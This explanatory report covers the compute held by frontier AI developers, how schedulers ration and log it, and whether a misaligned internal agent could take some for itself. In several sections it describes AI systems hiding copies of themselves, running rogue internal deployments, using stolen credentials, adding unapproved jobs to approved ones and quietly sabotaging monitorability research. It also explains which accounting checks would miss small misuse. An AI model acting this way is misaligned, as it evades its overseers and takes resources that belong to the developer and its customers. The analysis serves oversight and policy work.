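# Compute available without payment to AI systems deployed inside frontier developers

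## What compute frontier developers have, and how AI systems inside them come to use it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell access to these models and also use them in-house. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own, now do much of the in-house work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

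Work of this kind requires compute, meaning chips and time on them. Anyone outside a developer has to pay for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, assumes a 2024 cloud price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. At $2 an hour, a thousand H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. A criminal running a stolen model would have to find that money, and so would an AI system that had copied itself onto the open internet. An agent inside a developer already runs on machines the developer pays for. If that agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend, it might not need money at all. But the developer's controls might leave it so little compute for its own use that being inside a company with a million chips would hardly help.

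### The size of the fleets

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates in this unit for five developers at the end of December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running a trained model to produce output).

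| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because only OpenAI, of the five, has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts to chips.

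The 1.9 gigawatts could be the power drawn by computing equipment alone, or could also include cooling and losses. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the equipment alone; in the remaining cases it divides the figure by 1.1 to 1.7 to remove the overhead. After also allowing for rounding and for error in OpenAI's own count, Epoch AI estimates a median of 1,950 megawatts for the equipment, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

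Epoch AI then converts the megawatts into chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. An H100 with its share of the server and surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt powers roughly 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. The estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents implies about 890 per megawatt, which is between those two figures, as expected for a fleet of mixed age. A longer installation lag would lower the total, because fewer of the chips added in 2025 would be Blackwells.

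As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the two totals, read off the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divided it by the going price of a chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million chips, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which is very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (506,000 from spending, 384,000 from power), though their intervals overlap. Both presumably rely on OpenAI's own numbers, so their agreement is better evidence that Epoch AI's conversions are sound than that OpenAI's disclosures are accurate.

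Anthropic's row is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggested several explanations, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year, which fits newer evidence. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2025 was $2.33 billion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of $7.3 billion for the whole year. If the two figures count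 the same things, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half, more than double the first, which would help explain how it could have a large fleet in December despite a modest bill for the year.

Compute at Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is hard to estimate for a different reason. Their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and outsiders do not know how these are split between the frontier labs, cloud customers and ad ranking, so the intervals for both labs are wide. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips sat in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

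These figures are for December 2025, and the fleets have grown a lot since. On 25 September 2026, Musk said SpaceX had about 780,000 Nvidia chips at the two Memphis sites, most of them newer and faster than the H100 (quoted in Heffernan, *SpaceX*). SpaceX rents out a good part of these to Anthropic and other companies, so the count does not show how much SpaceXAI uses. Anthropic's prospectus gives its spending in dollars but not its capacity in gigawatts. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $8.95 billion in the previous six months, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. By 10 November its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, totalled $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario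 Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

OpenAI has no public prospectus, because it filed confidentially and has put off its listing until 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI takes this to mean roughly another fourfold rise in computing power. If the forecasts hold, OpenAI would have close to 7 million H100-equivalents.

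### What the machines are doing

Research compute is the share of a developer's compute used for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September of that year. These figures are approximate because the documents included projections for the final quarter and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs. In 2025, when OpenAI had many more customers, the split was about even.

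Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware calculates that of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went on serving paying customers and at least 66% (about $5.9 billion) on training, research and internal use, with free access to Claude making up the rest. When Claude works as an agent for Anthropic's own engineers, this is inference, but Anthropic books the cost together with research. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the $5.9 billion went on training new models and how much on running Claude for staff.

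Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, which produce the models that developers release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of these runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

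The OpenAI figure involves some guesswork. For GPT-4.5, one of the larger models in the sample, Epoch AI multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price. The low values give about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even at the top of that range, most of the $5 billion went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. It is harder to say whether the same holds for a frontier developer in 2026, since Anthropic does not separate final runs from the rest.

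A frontier developer does not know in advance which ideas will work at scale, so it tries many of them in small experiments before committing to one large run. These jobs start, fail, restart and change purpose from week to week. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Denain and Wu's percentages measure spending, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation. An agent looking for compute that nobody is watching closely would more likely find it among the experiments, where an extra job looks much like all the others. A final run has a fixed plan, and engineers work to keep its machines constantly busy.

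### Who owns the hardware, and who pays

Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware OpenAI and Anthropic use. These partners are principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic, which added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on leaked accounts of OpenAI, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft.

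Recent deals follow the same leasing pattern. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In November it signed a six-year contract with the cloud company TensorWave for another 457 megawatts of AMD chips, according to Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. That fairly minor contract covers more than twice the power of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2023. Even in "Anthropic Direct", its plan for data centres of its own, Anthropic leases the computing capacity from partners who provide the land, the power and the day-to-day operation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

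A developer can use a data centre it doesn't own, as with Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres. SpaceX's AI arm built it and trained its own models there. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, so Claude can run on chips that SpaceX still owns. Tom's Hardware reports that either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027, so SpaceX could then let someone else use the machines within months.

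Most of Anthropic's other contracts are far more rigid. It owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Under terms like these, an agent that uses otherwise idle chips adds almost nothing to Anthropic's bill.

Compute that an agent uses without paying may well cost the developer money. Anthropic describes itself as working in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and it buys more at short notice when its long-term capacity runs out. It bought $5.0 billion of this short-notice capacity in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as calling the prices significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. An hour of compute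 that an agent takes for its own ends may therefore be one that a customer would have paid for, or one that Anthropic must replace at the higher price. This gives the developer a commercial reason to care how its compute is used.

Paying for a machine also doesn't guarantee control of it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own servers, using capacity that may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over such compute and be unable to switch it to research. An agent with all the permissions of an OpenAI engineer presumably couldn't redirect it either.

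### Three meanings of "having" compute

A developer's total compute is a poor guide to what any one agent can do, partly because "having compute" can mean several things. In an ordinary case, a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a change in the training data makes a small model better at arithmetic.

To work on the task, the agent needs inference servers, whose chips hold the underlying model and process each word it reads or writes. The developer starts these servers and decides how many there are. The agent has some control over what it uses them for, since it could spend part of its reasoning on something the researcher never asked for. This gives it more thinking by the same model, within any limits the developer places on the session. It cannot use the servers to train a new model, at least not without breaking into the software that manages them.

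The test requires training a small model twice, once on the old data and once on the new. The agent does this on compute where it is allowed to launch jobs. It writes a training script and submits it to the scheduler, the software that decides when and on which machines of a cluster each job runs. The job counts against the researcher's or project's quota. Being able to launch jobs gives the agent much more power, because a job can be nearly anything, including a training run, a data-processing task, or another copy of a language model with its own instructions.

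An agent could also reach compute without approval. It might find a colleague's password in a shared file, a cluster with overly loose permissions, or machines that are reserved for another team but idle overnight. Because the developers rent their hardware, an agent that gained access to an account staff use to order cloud capacity could also add machines at the developer's expense. The amount within reach depends far more on the quality of the developer's security than on the number of chips it has, and it can change in an afternoon when an administrator corrects a setting.

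These quantities could differ enormously for the same agent, which might run on a handful of chips, have permission to use a few hundred, and be able to reach many thousands with one stolen password. How sharply the chips it may use are separated from those it could reach this way depends on how a developer organises its machines. Anthropic tells investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it has built a coordination layer that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This suggests that research machines are often separated by software from the ones serving customers, and an agent that writes most of the company's code may be able to change that software. But Anthropic's statement is about planning and cost, so it does not follow that one set of credentials opens everything.

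An agent can also use approved compute for a purpose that was never approved. The researcher in the example approved an experiment on arithmetic. If the agent adds an unrelated training run to the same job, the run stays on permitted machines and within the agent's quota, so the scheduler has no basis for rejecting it. Only someone who looked at what the job was doing would find out.

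## The view that internal deployment makes outside fundraising unnecessary

The agent in that example gains one extra training run. A much bolder view is that a misaligned system inside a frontier developer would never have to raise money, because it would start with more compute than it could soon buy. The case for this combines claims from several authors:

1. Developers use their most capable models themselves before releasing them.
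2. A model working inside the company has broader permissions than the copies customers use, including permission to launch jobs on the company's machines.
3. The developer has already paid for those machines, or has committed to pay, and they already hold the model's weights (the learned numbers a machine needs in order to run the model).
4. Running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training it did, so the machines that trained a model can run a huge number of copies.
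5. A system controls the compute it runs on.
6. A misaligned system inside a frontier developer therefore starts with more compute than any outside fundraising could soon buy.

Early internal use and the location of the weights are matters of fact. Permissions are too, but developers have published little about them. Running today's models takes little compute compared with training them, though the highest estimates of how many copies could run come from forecasts about future models and hardware. The conclusion depends on the claim about control, which is an assumption.

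One percent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that much compute would cost an outsider roughly $300 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's compute, but a system starting outside with no money would first have to obtain the $300 million.

### Early use and broad permissions

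*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, collects public information on the time between internal use and release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that companies generally use their most powerful systems internally for months before release.

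Stix and colleagues forecast that companies will keep more of their best models to themselves, perhaps permanently. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and selling it would also help competitors. But developers need customers to pay for their data centres, which gives them a reason to release their models.

There is less evidence about permissions. In 2025 Stix and colleagues found no public information on what internal systems could access, so they inferred it from the work such systems would do. A system that helps build its successor needs compute for experiments, tools to analyse the results and a way to add code to the company's codebase. Unless the developer sets limits, the system might also be able to read and change its own weights, its training process or the software that monitors it. Every added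 permission makes the system more useful and harder to oversee, and a developer competing closely with others has a strong reason to grant it.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list launching training runs among the permissions that internal systems can have but customers' copies never get. They add that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. But they too mostly describe what internal systems can be allowed to do, and don't document any particular system's access to compute. Claude's large share of Anthropic's code shows that it can write to the codebase, but not how many chips it can use without asking anyone.

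### How many copies the training hardware could run

The best-known calculation is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still be dangerous if there were enough of them. His inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which estimates the compute needed to train and run an AI system that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

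Karnofsky assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or a little over 300 million years. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

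The result is a total running time, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the machines are. If training took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at a time. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as much hardware, which could run well over a billion copies.

Both inputs are guesses about a system that did not exist in 2022. Karnofsky chose values consistent with the system arriving around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run it is a tenth of Bio Anchors' central estimate, and his figure for training compute is about ten times what that report expected to be available by then. He says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies but a later arrival.

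No developer had hardware on this scale at the end of 2025. All of OpenAI's chips at that point, running nonstop at their rated speed, would need about nine years to perform 10³⁰ operations. At Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, they could support some 34 million copies, and fewer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) also estimated tens of millions for OpenAI, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

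The claim that running a model takes little compute compared with training it holds up well, even leaving aside the hundreds of millions. But these figures all describe capacity, and when a training run ends, the developer usually wants the machines for the next run, for experiments or for customers. The important figure for a misaligned system is the share of the fleet that the developer gives to AI systems doing research.

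### The share of compute that goes to AI researchers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a fictional developer called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 and uses it for AI research instead. By March, thousands of copies have helped produce Agent-3, which OpenBrain also keeps in-house. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms still improve only about four times as fast as before, because other parts of research limit progress.

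The scenario's compute supplement estimates how a company like this would divide its machines. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, separates the compute used to run research agents from the compute used for experiments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Running research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
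| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |

In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the agents run on about 900,000 H100-equivalents, while their experiments use more than 5 million. Dean keeps the agents' share at 6% because more agents would leave too little compute for experiments. If this is right, most of the compute within a research agent's reach will be in the jobs it launches rather than in the servers that run it.

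After adjusting for speed, Dean and Karnofsky give nearly the same estimate of the compute each copy needs. Dean allows about 400,000 H100-equivalents for 300,000 copies in early 2027, or 1.3 each, whereas Karnofsky's copies each need about a twentieth of an H100. But Dean's copies think roughly 20 times as fast as a person, which accounts for most of the difference. The agreement is some reassurance, because Dean and Karnofsky reach their figures in very different ways.

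The division of compute is the least reliable part of the supplement, and Dean calls it "a best guess not an informed forecast". The totals look accurate so far. The supplement's average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 is about midway between Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of that year. The 4% share for experiments in 2024 looks too low, because Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. Dean's training category is broader than theirs, which may explain part of the gap.

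A note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025 also pushed back by a year and a half the median forecast for when an AI system will outperform the best human coders, although 2027 remained a serious possibility. The late-2027 column is therefore better read as describing a company whose AI systems have taken over most of its research, whenever that happens.

### How a scheming system could gather resources

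Stix and colleagues describe how a misaligned system might use such a position to gain power through scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Such a system could have reason to gather compute whatever its final goal was, because resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

In their example, a developer gives a highly capable system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third. The developer is impressed and gives it harder problems, more resources and more freedom. The system then runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people trying to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets around a rule or secures extra resources, its research goes better, which reinforces the behaviour. In the most extreme version, it ends up seeking power for its own sake. By then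 it might have hidden copies of itself, full administrator rights in the company's data centres and large secret research projects, for example on how to copy itself out of the company.

Other authors describe a similar end point. Acharya and Delaney warn of AI systems that make rogue copies of themselves on company servers. Karnofsky imagines AI systems using a company's server farm as their headquarters, with what he calls "fakery" making the staff see only machines working hard for the company. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris described the general possibility of an AI system running on its developer's own machines without the developer's knowledge or permission, and named it a rogue internal deployment. According to Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, this can be substantially worse than a system stealing its own weights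 and running elsewhere, partly because the internal system might have much more compute.

The early part of Apollo's story is easy to believe, since companies give more work and resources to tools that save them money. The later part is much more speculative. It requires a system that learns from small evasions to seek power in general, and then breaks into well-defended machines without anyone noticing. Stix and colleagues wrote the scenario to argue for better governance, so they also assume that the developer's governance is inadequate. By their own account, the scheming that researchers had seen by 2025 was incompetent and took place in controlled settings.

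### Compute that the developer assigns willingly

A version of the argument that keeps only the early part is harder to dismiss. In this version, the developer assigns the system more and more compute because its research is good, and the system uses its influence over that research to serve its own goals, without ever stealing a password or hiding a copy.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to suggest 20 changes to the training of the next model, test them and report which ones work. One promising change would make the next model's reasoning easier for people to monitor. The agent could leave it off the list, or test it with badly chosen settings and report that it made no difference. The developer would have approved every job. To catch the agent, someone would have to notice that the research was worse than it should have been. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3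 does in one.

The scenario's next model, Agent-4, takes this course. According to a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is misaligned but appears compliant, and it subtly undermines oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 doesn't need a secret data centre for this, because OpenBrain is going to train Agent-5 anyway. Someone with a billion dollars could rent a lot of chips, but couldn't use the money to decide what goes into a frontier developer's next model. The successor would also remain after the developer shut down the original system.

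A system may also be able to do more over time with the compute it has been assigned. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. They then imagine an AI system raising the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Since the square root of 9 is 3, a threefold gain that used to take a year would take six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, although at triple the rate it would take only four months. In either case, a system could soon do much more with a fixed number of chips, without anyone having to buy anything.

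But a system in this position keeps its compute only as long as the developer likes the results, so most of its work must be useful. It could influence a choice between two experiments far more easily than it could spend months on a large project with no value to the company.

The developer must also let the system choose what to study, which is a bigger concession than letting it write code. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still relies on its human staff for this kind of judgement in March 2027.

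### Whether running on compute means controlling it

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a system controls the compute it runs on. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 copies of a model as research agents. Each copy works on a task that someone at the company or another agent gave it, and its session ends when the developer's software ends it. The compute goes to the developer's work, except for any reasoning that a copy diverts to something else.

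To act as one force, the 300,000 copies would need to share a goal, find ways to communicate and agree on when to act. Karnofsky assumes this in his calculation. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity so that he can examine whether they would win, and he leaves why they would do so for later posts. His 300 million is thus an estimate of how many copies the hardware could run, and it doesn't show whether those copies would work together against their developer.

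He also doesn't think that access to a company's servers would be enough. In his appendix, AI systems that have turned against people still need property that is safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or send money to outside bank accounts and buy property with it. They might instead deceive the company about what its server farm is doing, and use the time this gains them to set up a base elsewhere. In a world where people run very few AI systems, he describes a single system that hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits human allies and earns money to acquire more. So although the argument's most impressive number comes from him, he expects a misaligned system to go on raising money.

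The Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows the same difficulty. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* recounts. By Dean's figures, a company at that stage would be running its research agents on close to a million H100-equivalents. Agent-4 loses access to all of that compute because the company decides to stop running it.

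## The view that internal compute is rationed, recorded and revocable

Agent-4's shutdown points to a more general argument against the idea that a misaligned system could sustain itself on its developer's compute. Compute is a frontier developer's scarcest input, so managers budget it, teams compete for it, and software counts each job against a person's or project's quota. An agent inside the company owns no chips and works within its user's quota, so anything it takes for itself reduces a share that someone else was counting on.

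The full case for this view requires combining engineers' descriptions of schedulers, reporting on how OpenAI allocates its chips, and figures OpenAI published in September 2026. The engineers were writing about efficiency, not misaligned AI, so applying their work to this question takes some inference.

### Competition for chips inside a developer

A company with a million chips can still run short of compute. In March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator that went viral, and the company did not have enough compute to keep up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman later said the company had moved "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users. Gizmodo quotes him as calling this "sacrificing the future for the present". In 2026 he told a conference that the world would not have enough compute to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. An OpenAI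 memo quoted in Futurism's *Bragging Rights* describes compute as "now a product constraint".

A dispute inside OpenAI suggests that the compute shortage was real, although the company has a reason to stress it because it raises money to buy chips. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team called Superalignment, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six sources who said the team never received anything close to that. They said it had an ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down.

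One source said nobody had settled what the 20% meant. It could have been 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

If a team that was publicly promised chips and led by a co-founder of the company could not get them, an agent could hardly expect to build up a large allocation without anyone asking what it was for. The episode is less reassuring in that, according to Kahn's sources, the team's share depended on having someone with enough political capital to argue for it. A misaligned agent might work for a team that has such a person, and the team that lost out was the one studying how to control AI.

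Meta describes a more formal process for its AI training hardware, coordinated by a central capacity team. Leaders weigh the expected returns and approve a plan, the company orders servers to match, and the teams that run the machines then allocate capacity and meter its use. By the time an agent's job arrives, people have already decided roughly what most of the chips are for.

### One job, from request to bill

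Suppose an agent asks for 64 chips for 24 hours to test a change in training data. That is 1,536 chip-hours, or about $3,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

Frontier developers have disclosed little about the schedulers that would handle this request. The best descriptions come from Google and Meta, the parent companies of two of them. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that ran Google's applications, from Gmail to large data-processing jobs. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's scheduler for training AI models, which managed on the order of 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. The rules of Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, are also public. These sources don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic schedules compute, and Google's system may have changed a good deal since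 2015.

By Meta's standards, the agent's job is large but not unusual. The median GPU job there used 16 GPUs, and the 90th percentile was 64.

Every Borg job has an owner, whose name forms part of the network address of each of the job's tasks. Software can launch jobs too, as Google's data-processing software did long before AI agents existed. An agent would presumably launch jobs under the account of the researcher who started it, so its permissions would depend on that account. Some accounts have special privileges. Administrators, for example, can change or delete any job on the machines they manage.

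The next limit is the quota. In Borg, a quota sets the most processing power, memory and storage that a user can request at a given priority, usually for a period of months, and Borg immediately rejects a job that exceeds it. MAST limits the number of chips that a team can use at once. If the researcher's team had a quota of 512 chips and was using 480, the agent's job would bring the total to 544, which is over the limit. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes a similar arrangement on another shared cluster, where each group had its own queue and number of GPUs. A team can't save up unused quota of this kind, so if it leaves 64 of its 512 chips unused on Monday, its limit on Tuesday is still 512.

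These quotas, however, mainly guarantee prompt access to a certain number of chips, and serve less as a cap on total use. When a job puts a team over its limit, MAST moves the job to the lowest priority instead of refusing it. In Borg, every user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, although there are often no free machines on which to use it. Verma and colleagues also found that many users bought more quota than they needed, as insurance against a future shortage.

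Priority determines which jobs wait. Meta assigns each team one of seven priority levels based on business needs. Among jobs at the same level, MAST favours those that have waited longer and those from teams that have used less compute recently.

Slurm has a similar rule, called fair-share. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, in Slurm's documentation, explains that heavy past use pushes an account's jobs down the queue but never cuts the account off. In one sample configuration, a job can earn up to 10,000 points for fair-share and up to 1,000 for time spent waiting. If the researcher's account scores 0.2 on fair-share because of heavy use and a colleague's scores 0.6, the colleague's job starts 4,000 points ahead, which is more than the researcher's job can make up by waiting.

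The penalty fades with time. Under Slurm's default settings, the weight of past use halves every week. On a cluster that counted GPU time this way, the agent's 1,536 chip-hours would count as 768 after one week and 96 after four. Meanwhile, the researcher's other experiments would wait a little longer, giving them a small reason to notice the agent's use.

The scheduler then has to place the job. A training run needs all its chips at once, preferably close together and in the same region as its data. At Meta, the scheduler compares proposed locations from each region that has the data and the right hardware, then picks the one with the highest score. Unused chips are rare. Over two weeks, jobs held 98% of the available time on Meta's GPU machines. Even after MAST had spread the load between regions, demand from high-priority work alone equalled 98% of the GPUs in the busiest region.

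MAST therefore often takes chips from a running job to start a new one. It starts with the lowest-priority jobs, and among those the ones that have run longest, but it also tries to interrupt as few jobs as possible. If a new job needs 10 chips and three low-priority jobs hold 4, 5 and 12, MAST stops only the one with 12. It would be likely to stop an over-quota job that has held 64 chips for most of a day.

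On average, a job at Meta loses its chips once before it finishes. MAST saves a checkpoint before taking the chips, which is a copy of the job's state from which it can resume later. Borg killed lower-priority tasks and put them back in the queue. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that trains its own language models, says that when an urgent job needs machines, the company's scheduler chooses which jobs to interrupt so that it displaces as little work as possible. An agent that relied on low-priority capacity for a project of its own could lose it at any moment, even if no one suspected the agent.

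Whether or not a job finishes, Borg logs its submission, every task event and detailed resource usage in a read-only database that staff can search. Google uses this data to charge for usage, investigate failures and plan purchases. High-priority quota costs more than low-priority quota. In a system like this, someone would be billed for the agent's $3,000 job.

OpenAI can evidently trace at least some use to individuals as well. *Research acceleration* (2026) ranks its researchers by how much they use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

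### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

The same post shows how quickly compute can move inside a frontier developer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have what its safety policy calls critical cyber capabilities. It responded by restricting Astra to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

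OpenAI gives only percentages, but they imply the proportions. The other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra-class models for a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of the Astra-class fall. Out of every 1,000 chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, about 255 were used for Astra-class models before the change and 104 afterwards. Other models went from 745 chips to 873. The total fell by about 2%, from 1,000 to 977.

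These figures support the view because OpenAI knew how many chips each class of model was using from week to week, and it could quickly move more than half of them away from one class. Researchers found other work for most of the freed chips within the same week, as one would expect where compute is scarce. In the post, OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research progress and suggests that it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

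The figures cover only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on 20 July, before the change, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Until 6 August, most of the Astra-class compute went to tests of the new safeguards, so some of the fall may reflect the end of those tests.

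The figures also don't show that OpenAI would notice a small misuse, because a weekly total for a class of models combines many jobs. If the analysed workloads used 100,000 chips, which is an assumption, the 2% fall would be about 2,300 chips, or some 35 jobs the size of the agent's running at once. An unapproved 64-chip job on another model would have raised that model class's total by less than 0.1%, and OpenAI would have counted it as part of the 17.2% rise.

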